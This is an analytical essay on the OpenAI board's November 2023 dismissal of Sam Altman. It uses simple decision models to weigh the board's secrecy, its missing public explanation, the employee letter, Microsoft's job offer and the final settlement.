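However, secrecy could only delay Altman's resistance. He was bound to learn of his dismissal, and he could then do nearly everything he might have done a week earlier. McCauley testified that the directors soon heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup." Secrecy did give the directors the advantage of having made and signed the decision before Altman could respond. But a majority that would have broken up after a leak was unlikely to hold after the announcement, when each director would be under more pressure.

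The value of secrecy also depended on how sure the directors were that the staff would accept Altman's removal. Suppose again that the removal is worth +1 if the staff accept it and −2 if they refuse. The directors can act at once, or they can first confide in a few people who know how the staff would react. If the plan leaks, the directors can no longer carry it out, and the result is worth zero.

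- If the directors are 99 percent sure of acceptance, acting at once is worth 0.97. Asking first is better only if the chance of a leak is below 2 percent.
- If they are 90 percent sure, asking first is better as long as the chance of a leak is below 22 percent.
- If they are 70 percent sure, it is better unless the chance of a leak is above 86 percent.

These figures overstate the value of consultation, because a few confidants could not predict the staff's reaction perfectly, and a leak might leave the board worse off than if it had done nothing. If a leak were worth −1, the three limits would fall to about 1, 11 and 35 percent. Overconfidence would still have an effect, because directors who were almost certain that the staff would accept the dismissal had good reason to tell nobody, which kept them from finding out that they were wrong.

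The risk of a leak also grows with each person who knows. If every confidant has a 10 percent chance of talking, the chance of a leak is 19 percent with two confidants and 65 percent with ten. That rules out anything like a poll of the staff, but not asking one or two senior people.

### Slower alternatives

The directors could have filled the empty board seats before deciding whether to remove Altman. Three experienced outsiders would have brought the knowledge of board matters that Sutskever thought the board lacked, without years of grievances against Altman. In the model, a board of nine is also much less likely than the actual board of six to block a good removal.

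But the board was already deadlocked over those seats, and Altman would have wanted a say in choosing the people who might judge him. If the four had enough votes to elect directors over his objections, doing so would have shown him that he had lost his majority. Recruiting directors would probably also have taken months, so this was the least practical option once relations had broken down.

An inquiry by outside lawyers would have addressed the memo's weaknesses more directly. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*, Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, says that attorney-client privilege protects the investigators' findings and that the inquiry helps head off later challenges from stakeholders. Independent findings would also have given the directors something to show skeptical staff.

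A full inquiry could hardly have stayed secret, since WilmerHale's took three months and dozens of interviews. But the directors could have asked for a much smaller one, such as a check of the safety committee's records, which might have settled how many GPT-4 enhancements the committee had approved. Interviews would have been riskier. If the lawyers had spoken to all six colleagues Sutskever was asked about, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would have been 47 percent. It would have been better to start with the records and perhaps Kwon, who could say what legal advice he had given.

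The directors could also have put Altman on leave while the lawyers worked. He might have fought a suspension as hard as a dismissal, and the staff might have supported him as strongly. But the directors could have presented a suspension as a way to find out the truth, and either side could have backed down from it more easily.

Murati was the obvious person at OpenAI to consult. The directors were going to tell her before the announcement anyway, and she had apparently kept her earlier conversations about Altman confidential. They could have asked her a week or two sooner whether she would serve as interim chief executive and explain to the staff why the board had acted. She might well have refused, since she says she wanted Altman to stay, and there was a real risk that she would warn him. But if she had refused, the directors would have learned, while they could still change course, that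 their main source and choice for interim chief executive did not support the decision.

Consulting Microsoft would have been much more dangerous, because it had billions of dollars at stake and worked closely with Altman. WilmerHale criticized the lack of advance notice to "key stakeholders", but the directors could have given notice without consulting anyone. They could have briefed Nadella a few hours before the announcement, when he would have had little time to stop it. That would have been courteous and might have made him less hostile, though it would not have tested whether the decision was wise.

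The last option was to give Altman a formal warning. The directors could have told him that they would dismiss him unless he disclosed his outside interests, reported safety decisions in writing and stopped lobbying against Toner. Schizer, the governance expert at the trial, testified that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of a board's work. A warning would have been an ordinary way to evaluate him.

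The directors had several reasons to think that keeping Altman on under conditions would fail. The two executives had told them that giving him feedback was pointless, and Murati had tried it in 2022. The board's efforts to improve its procedures had not restored its trust in him. If his main fault was dishonesty, the directors might also have been unable to tell whether he was keeping to the conditions. He would also have had time to organize against them.

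Those are serious objections, but feedback from a subordinate is different from an ultimatum from the only people who can fire you. Some of the conditions would also have been easy to check. If Altman had broken one, the directors could have told the staff what he had agreed to and how he had broken it.

A warning would not have put the directors' seats in immediate danger either. Altman would have had to win over two of the four to remove a third. Losing Sutskever alone would have ended the threat to fire Altman. But if the directors could not count on Sutskever's support through a few weeks of argument with Altman, they could not count on it after firing him either.

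## The announcement and the missing explanation

The directors had been discussing Altman for weeks, but they gave the public only two sentences about why they fired him. In OpenAI's 17 November announcement, they wrote that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job, and that they no longer had confidence in him. They gave more space to Murati, whom they called "uniquely qualified" to take over, and they expected a "seamless transition". They also wrote that Brockman would stay at the company and report to the chief executive, but he quit the same day.

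The charge sounds serious, but the announcement gives no hint of what Altman had been less than candid about. The wording could describe a chief executive who forgot to mention a product launch or one who hid a fraud. Readers had some reason to suspect serious misconduct, because the board had published an accusation at all. Companies normally send off an executive with faint praise, silence or a phrase about spending time with family, as Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) points out. DatacenterDynamics, a trade news site, took the charge to mean that Altman had lied to the board, and Fortune (2023) called it an "unexplained sin".

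The announcement probably hurt the directors more than a blander one would have. People who expected a scandal and then heard of none could easily conclude that the board had no good reason to fire Altman.

### What the staff heard

Sutskever met with staff on the afternoon of the firing. At least two employees asked him whether the firing was a coup or a hostile takeover, and he denied that it was. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, which dates the meeting to the next day, reports that he suggested Altman's removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AGI "that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been developing the technology too fast.

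On Saturday, however, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told the staff in a memo that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that the executives had since had several conversations with the board to find out the reasons. He said "definitively" that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about OpenAI's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. He attributed it to a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) prints the full text.

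Lightcap seems to have understood the directors fairly well, since his list of what the firing was not about is close to the one WilmerHale drew up four months later. But his summary is much kinder to Altman than theirs. The directors said Altman had lacked candor, while Lightcap described a breakdown in communication, which could have been anybody's fault. It is hard to see why a board would fire a successful chief executive over such a breakdown without trying to repair it first, so anyone who had read only the memo could reasonably have thought the directors had overreacted.

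On Sunday the directors tried again to explain the firing. In a statement that Field quotes from the trial exhibits, they called it "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and wrote that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. This was clearer than Friday's charge, but they again gave no example. Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement, apparently this one.

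Murati did hear the reasons that night. At about half past two on Monday morning she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". This contradicts a common version of the story, in which they never explained themselves even to her. In Zvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, they asked her to become interim chief executive without telling her why they had fired Altman. Both accounts can be true, because the request and the text were more than two days apart, but the directors had already chosen her replacement by the time she sent the text.

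Emmett Shear, the replacement, wrote on Twitter that the board had handled the process and communications "very badly" and that this had seriously damaged trust (Shear, 2023). He promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to produce a full report. In a postscript, he said he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning was "completely different from that".

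Shear didn't say what the board's reason was. "What was it then? Asking for humanity," one person replied, and another asked him to share the board's reasoning. Others wondered whether the word "specific" left room for a more general disagreement about safety. Shear had at least heard the board's case and was still willing to work for the people who made it, which is mild evidence that it was not absurd. But employees had now heard from a director, an executive and a new chief executive, and two of the three had mainly told them which explanations were wrong.

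On Tuesday 21 November, the day the two sides agreed on Altman's return, a person familiar with the directors' thinking gave Axios a decent explanation. The person said that the majority had gradually stopped trusting Altman to be candid, and that no single incident had led to the firing. The directors felt that they could not oversee the safe development of AI if they could not trust what he told them, though no leap in the technology had prompted the decision. This explanation accounts for both Sutskever's remark about humanity and Lightcap's memo in only a few sentences. But it came from an anonymous source, and too late to be of much use.

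### Why the directors said so little

The directors have never fully explained their silence during those five days. Insiders and outsiders have suggested several reasons for it, and Toner has given some reasons for withholding information later.

One reason was to protect Murati. According to a passage from Hagey's book quoted by the blogger Manton Reece (2025), the directors felt unable to reveal that she had supplied some of their most detailed evidence. They were counting on her to calm the staff, but she led a revolt against them. Toner's testimony suggests that Murati could have solved this problem herself. In Field's account, Toner called her "remarkably passive" after the firing and "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to it.

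Protecting a source is a good reason to keep quiet about what the source said, but not about complaints the directors could make from their own experience. Without mentioning Murati, they could have described the undisclosed ownership of the Startup Fund, the false report about the GPT-4 enhancements, or how they learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Zvi also points out that protecting her was no reason to withhold the explanation from her.

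Legal risk probably mattered too. In December 2023 Toner said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic, according to Robison (2023) in Fortune. Altman wondered in a text to Murati whether the directors were "ramped up for crazy lawsuits" against him. A detailed public accusation could have led to a defamation suit, and cautious lawyers tend to advise clients to say as little as possible. But the directors had already publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor, which exposed them to much of the legal risk and did very little to persuade people.

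The directors were also negotiating. Altman complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". If they thought they might have to work with him again within days, they had a reason not to publish a list of his alleged lies. No board member has cited this motive, but it would explain why the Sunday statement, issued as the talks were failing, was blunter than anything before it.

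A pattern was also hard to prove because, as Toner complained, Altman could explain away any single incident. Suppose that each incident is twice as likely if a chief executive is dishonest than if he is honest but careless, and that an employee starts with odds of 20 to 1 that Altman is honest. One incident lowers those odds only to 10 to 1. Five incidents, if they are independent, multiply the odds of dishonesty by 32, which makes it somewhat more likely than not that he is dishonest.

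The directors were right that one example would have convinced hardly anyone, but that was a reason to publish five instead of publishing none.

Since then, Toner has held back partly because of her confidentiality duties and the legal risk of contradicting herself. She also told The Cognitive Revolution that a full account would involve people who don't need to be involved. She did not publicly deny the story about the employees' letter and the supposed breakthrough, known as Q*, until 2025. She had not wanted to get ahead of OpenAI on the research behind it, which the company later released as its o1 and o3 models. She was one of the few people who could correct this false explanation of the firing, and it circulated for more than a year partly because she took her obligations seriously.

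The duty of confidentiality is a weaker excuse for how little the board explained in the first five days. Directors owe that duty to the company, and the four directors were then the entire board, so they presumably could have agreed to release more, at least about their own dealings with Altman.

### Explaining a decision after making it

Critics often conflate the complaint that the directors consulted too few people with the complaint that they explained too little. Consultation can change a decision, while an explanation given afterwards can change only how other people respond to it. The directors had a real argument for secrecy before the vote, since a leak could have stopped them, but that argument no longer applied after noon on Friday.

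An explanation matters most to people who had no part in a decision and must now live with it. OpenAI's staff could not tell whether the directors had a good case, a bad case or a private grudge. They could only go by how far they trusted four people, three of whom did not work there. The board was asking 770 employees, most of whom hardly knew the directors, to accept a new chief executive on its word. The directors should have recognized the employees' position, because they themselves had decided that they could not supervise the company by relying on the word of Altman, whom they didn't trust.

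Publishing reasons also lets other people find mistakes. If the directors had written that Altman misreported the legal department's advice on GPT-4 Turbo, Kwon could have confirmed or corrected the claim within the hour. The decision itself might also have been better, because a board that expects to publish its evidence on the first day has a strong incentive to find out beforehand which parts are secondhand.

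Bostrom and colleagues' model does not account for any of this, because in the model nothing anyone says after an initiative can change its value. But dismissing Altman had little value unless the staff accepted it, and that depended partly on what the directors told them. Even if the directors were right that OpenAI would be better off without him, the dismissal could have failed if nobody else had a reason to believe it.

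A majority vote, one of the paper's remedies, doesn't help with this either. The agreement of four directors is evidence that they were right, but only to people who know something about how they reached it. An employee who had never met Toner or McCauley and didn't know what they had seen could not tell whether all four directors had judged the matter carefully or three had adopted the fourth's view.

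### How the account came out

A week after Altman's return, Semafor reported that the board's original phrase was still the main public explanation for his firing, and that the lack of detail was unnerving some employees. Some of them had begun looking for jobs at other AI companies even after it was clear that he was coming back. Toner left the board around this time. According to The TED AI Show, she was advised to keep quiet during the internal investigation.

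WilmerHale finished that investigation in March 2024. When OpenAI announced the result, Taylor said that the new board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders (Fortune, 2024). The published summary confirmed that trust had broken down but didn't specify the cause.

The directors' own account followed in late May 2024, six months after the firing. On 26 May, Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist arguing that AI companies must not govern themselves. In a podcast interview released within days, Toner gave the first detailed public list of examples from someone who had voted. Neither woman had changed her mind, as the headline of BGR's *Ex-OpenAI board members have no regrets and still think Sam Altman needs to go* (2024) shows.

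Taylor replied for the new board in a statement that the podcast's host read at the end of the episode. He cited WilmerHale and noted that over 95 percent of employees, including senior leaders, had asked for Altman's reinstatement. He did not dispute any of Toner's examples. The 95 percent figure is a poor answer to them, because the employees asked for Altman's return before anyone on the board had told them about the examples.

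Few people inside OpenAI could back her up. According to Fortune, Vox reported that same month that employees could lose their equity if they broke a nondisparagement clause. The independent directors held no equity, so this threat did not apply to them, but it may have kept former colleagues from confirming the directors' accounts.

Toner gave the fullest account under oath on 6 May 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) describes it as one of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. According to Robertson and Lopatto, she traced the firing to a conversation that Sutskever had sought with her about his serious concerns. Even Nadella, who headed OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he never got a clear reason for the firing and that there "may have been some jealousy" on the board, the news site The Slop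 reports.

The directors' central claim hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. They accused Altman of a lack of candor on 17 November 2023, the anonymous source described a loss of trust four days later, and Toner said much the same in 2024 and 2026. This consistency makes it unlikely that they invented the reasons afterwards to excuse a failure. It also means they could have given most of Toner's 2024 account on the afternoon of the firing.

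### Would it have changed the outcome?

Several things suggest that an early explanation would have helped. Shear blamed poor communication for much of the damage to trust. Zvi, who thinks the directors were right to fire Altman, believes their failure to explain themselves largely caused Murati and the staff to turn on them. The unease Semafor found suggests that at least some employees still wanted to know more, even after their side had won.

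A summary of the case against Altman would probably not have persuaded most OpenAI employees, because the two colleagues who knew it best both ended up opposing the directors and wanting him back. Sutskever had written 52 pages of it. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots, and the directors told her the rest early on Monday. She responded by telling Altman she hoped that Nadella could "help undo this". She was the first to sign the employee letter, and Sutskever signed it too.

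This is because by then the argument was no longer mainly about Altman's honesty. Toner said on The TED AI Show that from early on the staff heard they had only two options: Altman would return at once with a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She thinks this was false, and the eventual deal matched neither option. But an employee who believed these were the only options could accept all her examples and still sign the letter.

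An account given on the first day would also have been weaker than the one available now, because in November 2023 nobody had testified and Murati was not willing to confirm her part in public. Altman would have answered each example with an innocent explanation, as he has since, and many employees would have believed him because they liked him and had done well under him.

Publishing a page of specific complaints on Friday afternoon might still have made some employees and executives hesitate before they took Altman's side. Few employees had chosen a side yet, and Lightcap and the other executives were trying to find out what had happened. The page would have been worth publishing even if it was unlikely to be enough. If the removal was worth +1 if the staff accepted it and −2 if they didn't, raising the chance of acceptance from 20 to 50 percent would have cut the expected loss from 1.4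 to 0.5.

To get much further than that, the directors would have needed Murati to join them on Friday and tell the staff that the complaints were true and that some were hers. She could have said this even while regretting the dismissal. A written explanation from the board might have made it easier for her, since she had asked the directors to "legitimize" their decision, but nothing she did that weekend suggests she was looking for a reason to defend it.

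## How employees and Microsoft reversed the decision

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff responded to the board in an open letter, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* prints in full. They wrote that they might resign and join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently" unless every current director resigned, two new lead independent directors took over, and Altman and Brockman returned. For the two seats they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, the former congressman who had left the board earlier that year.

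The letter's signatories argued that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They wrote that the directors had never produced written evidence despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati as interim chief executive against the company's interests. They also wrote that the board had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". The signatories wrote almost nothing about Altman himself and did not claim that he had been candid, so someone could accept everything in the letter and still think that the board was right to distrust him.

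The complaint about written evidence is odd because two of the signatories, Murati and Sutskever, knew that such evidence existed. Sutskever had written 52 pages of evidence against Altman, mostly from screenshots provided by Murati, whose name came first on the letter. The complaint may well have been accurate, since the directors apparently never gave the executives anything in writing. But most other people who read the letter would have concluded that the board had no evidence.

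The number of signatures rose quickly. Neowin reported nearly 500, while InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* and Fortune (2023) reported more than 500. The Sun Journal later reported more than 700 of roughly 770 employees. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 by the end of Monday. The usual figure is 745 of 770, or 96.8 percent, which leaves 25 people who did not sign.

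### Why the threat was credible

Employees who resign in protest normally give up their salaries and can't be sure that their colleagues will follow. Microsoft greatly reduced both risks overnight from Sunday to Monday, when it promised to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else from OpenAI who wanted to join a new AI research subsidiary. The signatories wrote that Microsoft had assured them of a place for every employee. They could therefore keep working with Altman and their colleagues, at the company that already supplied OpenAI's hardware.

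Other companies made it even easier for employees to leave. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries. One investor told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff.

Microsoft had little to lose. Nadella said in interviews that the company benefited whether Altman ran OpenAI or worked at Microsoft, and that he would support Altman either way. Murati testified that the staff, not Microsoft, organized the letter, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Trial*. Altman's message to OpenAI after his return suggests that Microsoft's job offer was a fallback, because he thanked its executives for being ready to take everyone in "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal" (OpenAI).

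Still, Nadella did more than offer jobs. He took part in the negotiation by helping to turn down a proposal for how OpenAI should be run. In one of the texts that Field describes, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to some new arrangement, and that Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it "doesn't work" and that they needed to prepare for "plan b". This is only Altman's account, and it doesn't contradict Nadella's sworn denial that he demanded Altman's reinstatement.

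Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, making a stake of one hundredth of 1 percent worth $8.6 million. Normally the sale would have given employees a reason to stay, because anyone who left might miss it. But press reports after the firing suggested that the sale was in danger, so staying no longer protected their money. The surest way to save the sale was to bring Altman back, and it went ahead after he returned.

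The sale probably made employees more sincere in demanding Altman's return than in threatening to resign. An employee with millions of dollars in OpenAI had a strong reason to ask for his return, but less reason to quit if the board refused, at least while the shares might still recover. The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and adding a name to a list of hundreds carried little risk. The directors evidently noticed this. According to The Irish Times, even after nearly everyone had signed, they were prepared to find out whether people would really leave.

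Nobody found out how many of the signatories would have left. Altman later wrote that OpenAI had not lost any employees, though three researchers had resigned and come back. But the threat could work even if some signatories were bluffing. If only half had meant it, OpenAI would have lost more than 370 people, probably including many whom other companies most wanted to hire. OpenAI's customers were already asking its rivals Anthropic and Cohere about alternatives.

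Venture capital investors were also looking into legal action to force the board to reverse its decision, and one told the Financial Times that it "could come as soon as tomorrow". This was a weaker threat, because the directors owed their legal duty to the charity's mission and the investors had signed papers acknowledging that the mission came first.

### Why people signed

The three researchers who resigned on Friday night, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, are the best evidence of loyalty to Altman. They left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before there was a letter to sign. According to Sutskever's memo, Altman had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things, yet Pachocki quit in protest at the dismissal Sutskever had voted for. Pachocki may have fared better than Sutskever in that episode, or he may never have seen it as lying.

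For most employees, it is much harder to tell loyalty from money. People who thought OpenAI was doing good work and also owned a piece of it had two reasons to want it to survive, and they probably didn't ask themselves which was stronger. It would be unfair to assume that 745 people signed to protect a share sale, though the $86 billion valuation very likely affected how they saw the mission.

Employees also faced social pressure to sign. Over the weekend hundreds of them had posted hearts on X to show that they wanted Altman back, and many had posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people", so anyone who stayed silent was easy to notice. By Monday night the 25 people who had not signed also had to consider that Altman might soon be their boss again. Toner has said that many employees were afraid of him, and if so, some of those who signed would have been relieved to see him go.

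Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* that she signed the employees' letter only because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety. She understood at the time that the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate" was for Altman to return, according to a trial report on the website SarkariForms.

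Campbell later left OpenAI after it dissolved her team, and Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, so she had some reason to play down her support for Altman. But her explanation is coherent. She also testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones (The Mendocino Voice). She valued the old directors' experience but signed the letter demanding their removal because she expected the alternative to be worse. Nobody knows how many others signed for the same reason, and it can't be inferred from the number of signatures.

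### Murati's change of role

Murati had been one of the board's main sources of complaints about Altman, but within about two months she was leading the effort to bring him back. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article about Hao's *Empire of AI*, describes her reversal as even more baffling than the board's defeat.

She and Altman exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him from a meeting with the directors that things looked "directionally very bad". He asked to join, but she said the board didn't want him there. When he asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter, she answered that it "wouldn't matter".

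That last exchange means Altman knew about the letter in advance and discussed its timing with the person who signed it first, but it does not make him the author. Early on Monday, Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. He asked whether it was real this time. "It seems so," she wrote. "Ilya signed our petition."

In her deposition, Murati stood by her criticism of Altman but called her concerns "completely management related". She had wanted him to lead more clearly and stop undermining her. A senior executive can want that from a chief executive and still be appalled when the board fires him, especially if she thinks the company will not survive it.

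At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without her. She recalled that the events looked chaotic from outside, but that she had known at every point that she needed to provide stability and get the team working again (凤凰网科技). Her account is nearly the opposite of Toner's, which described her as waiting to see which way the wind would blow.

The two descriptions may apply to different days. Toner complained that Murati did nothing to defend the decision to her own team after the firing, and none of the published texts contradicts that. By Sunday Murati was actively helping the decision's opponents. On Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. She sent this message during the crisis, unlike her remarks in 2026,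 so it is good evidence that she really feared the team would scatter.

At the same conference, Murati argued that the AI industry has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). OpenAI's nonprofit board was one of the few, and she had done as much as anyone to defeat it. She could reply that a check is not much use if it destroys the company it is supposed to restrain.

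### Why Sutskever signed

Sutskever posted on Monday morning that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions and had never intended to harm OpenAI. He also signed the letter, which meant demanding his own resignation, though The Irish Times noted that he had not said he would leave the board. He told the jury in 2026 that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

Other motives are possible. Employees had been pressing him all weekend to change sides, and he had a very large stake in OpenAI. He said in his deposition that on the Saturday after the firing he had not been worried about losing it. We have only his word for that, but he had already put the stake at risk by voting to dismiss Altman, so greed alone would not explain his behavior.

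He had also seen his fellow directors consider two outcomes he detested, a merger with Anthropic and the end of OpenAI. Both would have made it easier for him to break with them, though he has not given either as his reason for signing.

Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still outvote Sutskever after he changed sides, because the board had four members once Altman and Brockman left it. Under the 2016 bylaws, he could have slowed them down by refusing to sign a written consent, but they could then have called a meeting with 48 hours' notice. His change of sides hurt them mainly because he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI. That left three outsiders defending a decision whose best-informed supporter had publicly said he regretted it.

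When Sutskever signed the employees' letter, he had learned over the weekend that they would not accept Altman's dismissal. Nothing he has said since suggests that he had also learned that Altman was honest, so his signature should not be read as evidence of that.

### The board's attempts to hold on

By Saturday, according to press reports at the time, the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but they let the deadline pass. On Sunday they looked for a new chief executive instead. They could hardly keep Murati, whom they had told to replace Altman, because she was by then trying to rehire him. Altman texted her that night to ask whether D'Angelo knew that she had rehired him, and she said yes.

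Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alex Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, reportedly turned down the job of interim chief executive before Emmett Shear accepted it. Murati described Shear to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Dozens of employees responded to his appointment by announcing that they would resign, and on Monday afternoon Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, called on Shear to quit.

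Appointing Shear made some sense if the directors thought the staff would calm down once they had a chief executive and a few quiet days. But it also made the staff think Altman was not coming back, a few hours before Microsoft offered them somewhere else to work. The signatories cited Murati's replacement as one of their grievances. Shear lasted about two days. His main achievement was helping to bring Altman back, and Altman afterwards thanked him for a "key and constructive role" in reaching the settlement.

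The directors also sought new leaders for the company in talks with Anthropic, which Sutskever described at his deposition. He testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal to merge the two companies and have Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership, though he did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then held a call with Anthropic that included Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever remembered the Anthropic side as excited but worried about practical obstacles, which he could not specify. He thought those obstacles ended the discussions, which he called extremely brief. The Information, reporting on the deposition, noted that the deal could have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

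Sutskever said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" of the merger than he was, and that none of them opposed it. Toner described it less enthusiastically, as one of several difficult options to consider. Press reports in 2023 said that Amodei simply turned the board down. All of these accounts can be true if Anthropic was interested on the first call and then thought about what a merger would involve. Sutskever is the only participant who has publicly described that call in any detail, and he hated the proposal, so his memory of who was enthusiastic deserves some caution.

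The merger had some appeal on paper because the Amodeis had helped run OpenAI before founding Anthropic, and they cared about safety. But it would have required OpenAI's 770 employees to accept a rival as their boss on a weekend when they had refused to accept Shear. Anthropic was right to worry about the practical obstacles if these included resistance from OpenAI's staff.

### Whether the mission could survive the company

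The remark about OpenAI's destruction hurt the board more than anything else its members said that weekend. The signatories wrote that the directors had "informed" the leadership team of it, as though announcing a plan. According to Sutskever, Toner was only replying to an argument the executives had made, though he added that her wording was even blunter than his.

OpenAI's Charter makes the remark less reckless. It says that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A director who takes the Charter seriously has to accept that some circumstances could justify the end of the company.

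Toner's position also mattered for the bargaining. If directors will never accept losing the company, anyone who can credibly threaten to destroy it can overrule them, which leaves them little power to dismiss the chief executive. To keep that power, they have to be willing to lose the company, or at least seem willing. Murati believed they were willing, and told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

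But the board's willingness to see the company destroyed could only put pressure on people who would lose more than the directors. The employees could continue their work at Microsoft. They might lose their shares, but they would keep their colleagues and Altman. The directors would lose their only means of influencing the technology, which would go to a company with no obligation to them. The remark therefore gave the staff no reason to back down, and they quoted it in their letter.

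### The settlement

The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday night. The staff got most of what they had asked for, but not all of it.

| What the employees demanded | What they got |
|---|---|
| The resignation of all current directors | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, but D'Angelo stayed |
| Two new lead independent directors, such as Taylor and Hurd | Taylor as chairman, and Summers |
| The reinstatement of Altman and Brockman | Both returned to the company, but not to the board |

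Murati became chief technology officer again. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct, which the signatories had not mentioned. Microsoft, which had learned of the firing just before it was announced, received a nonvoting observer on the new board. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" toward Sutskever and was discussing how Sutskever could continue working at OpenAI.

These concessions were valuable to the departing directors. Suppose they valued OpenAI without Altman at +1, a mass departure to Microsoft at −2, and giving in completely at −1.5. They should then have held out as long as they saw more than a 17 percent chance that the staff would stay. If the concessions raised the value of a deal to −0.5, holding out made sense only if that chance was above 50 percent. With 747 signatures on the letter, a director could perhaps still put the chance at 20 percent, but hardly above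 50. A face-saving deal was therefore in Altman's interest as well as theirs, since a demand for total surrender might have persuaded them to risk a mass departure.

### What 745 signatures are worth

The most flattering interpretation of the letter is that a large group corrected a small group's mistake. If the 745 signatures were independent judgments, and each employee had just a 51 percent chance of being right, the odds that the majority was right would be more than three trillion to one, even counting the 25 who did not sign as votes for the board. Nobody should be that sure of anything about OpenAI, so the assumption of independence must be badly wrong.

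Correlated errors shrink a crowd very quickly. If N people's errors all have the same correlation r with one another, the average of their opinions is only as accurate as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent ones:

| Correlation between any two employees' errors | Independent judgments to which 745 signatures are equivalent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 745 |
| 0.01 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined judgment of OpenAI's whole staff is about as informative as that of two independent people. With the same correlation, the combined judgment of the four directors is as informative as that of 1.6 independent people. Adding several hundred more employees would make almost no difference, because they would share the same errors.

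The staff's errors were probably closely correlated. Most of them had no evidence about Altman's honesty except their own dealings with him, two sentences from the board, and whatever the executives told them. They worked for the same company, had a stake in the same share sale, and belonged to the same group of friends. They also signed one after another and could see or hear how many had signed before them. Late signers had good reason to think that Murati and Sutskever knew more than they did.

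Some employees signed because they feared a mass departure, whatever they thought of Altman. An employee with Campbell's preferences would most like to see OpenAI intact without Altman (+1), would put up with his return (0), and would hate to see everyone move to Microsoft (−2). She should support his return once she thinks the chance of a mass departure is above one third. When the first few people sign, she may well hold back. By the time 500 of 770 have signed, the chance looks far higher, so she signs too, which makes it look higher still to the next person. With these preferences, the last 245 people would have signed because the first 500 had, even if all 245 agreed with the board.

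The directors still could not have ignored the letter. They had needed to be right both about Altman and about whether the staff would accept his removal. The letter was poor evidence about Altman's honesty, but by signing it the staff were refusing to accept his removal, and it made no difference whether they refused out of conviction or because everyone else had.

### A veto and a tug-of-war

The letter worked as a veto, although the employees had no formal vote. In the pure spoiler case, one pessimist is enough to block an action, but the employees could block the dismissal only together. As a group, they became one of several parties whose cooperation the dismissal needed. It had first required all four directors to agree. It then also required Murati to back it, most of the staff to stay, and Microsoft not to offer them all jobs.

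Suppose that Murati, the staff as a bloc and Microsoft each judged a good removal (V* = +1) independently, and as well as one director would. Even after all four directors had approved it, at least one of these three would have blocked it 40 percent of the time. All seven would have approved a good removal only 30 percent of the time, and they would almost never have approved a bad one.

These extra vetoes would be worth having if the directors were very likely to be wrong. Suppose the directors all relied on a single estimate, which is the assumption least favorable to them, and their unanimous vote was therefore right with odds of about 5 to 1. Even then, 68 percent of the removals that the other three parties blocked would have been good ones. The vetoes would be more useful if the directors' judgment was worse than that.

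This also assumes that all three wanted the common good. If money was the deciding reason for most of the staff, they would have blocked a good removal as readily as a bad one, and the letter would be evidence only of OpenAI's financial value. Campbell's testimony and the Friday resignations suggest that money was not everyone's reason. But even if every employee was sincere, they could still have had the wrong incentives, because everything that made Altman valuable to the shareholders also made him look valuable to the mission.

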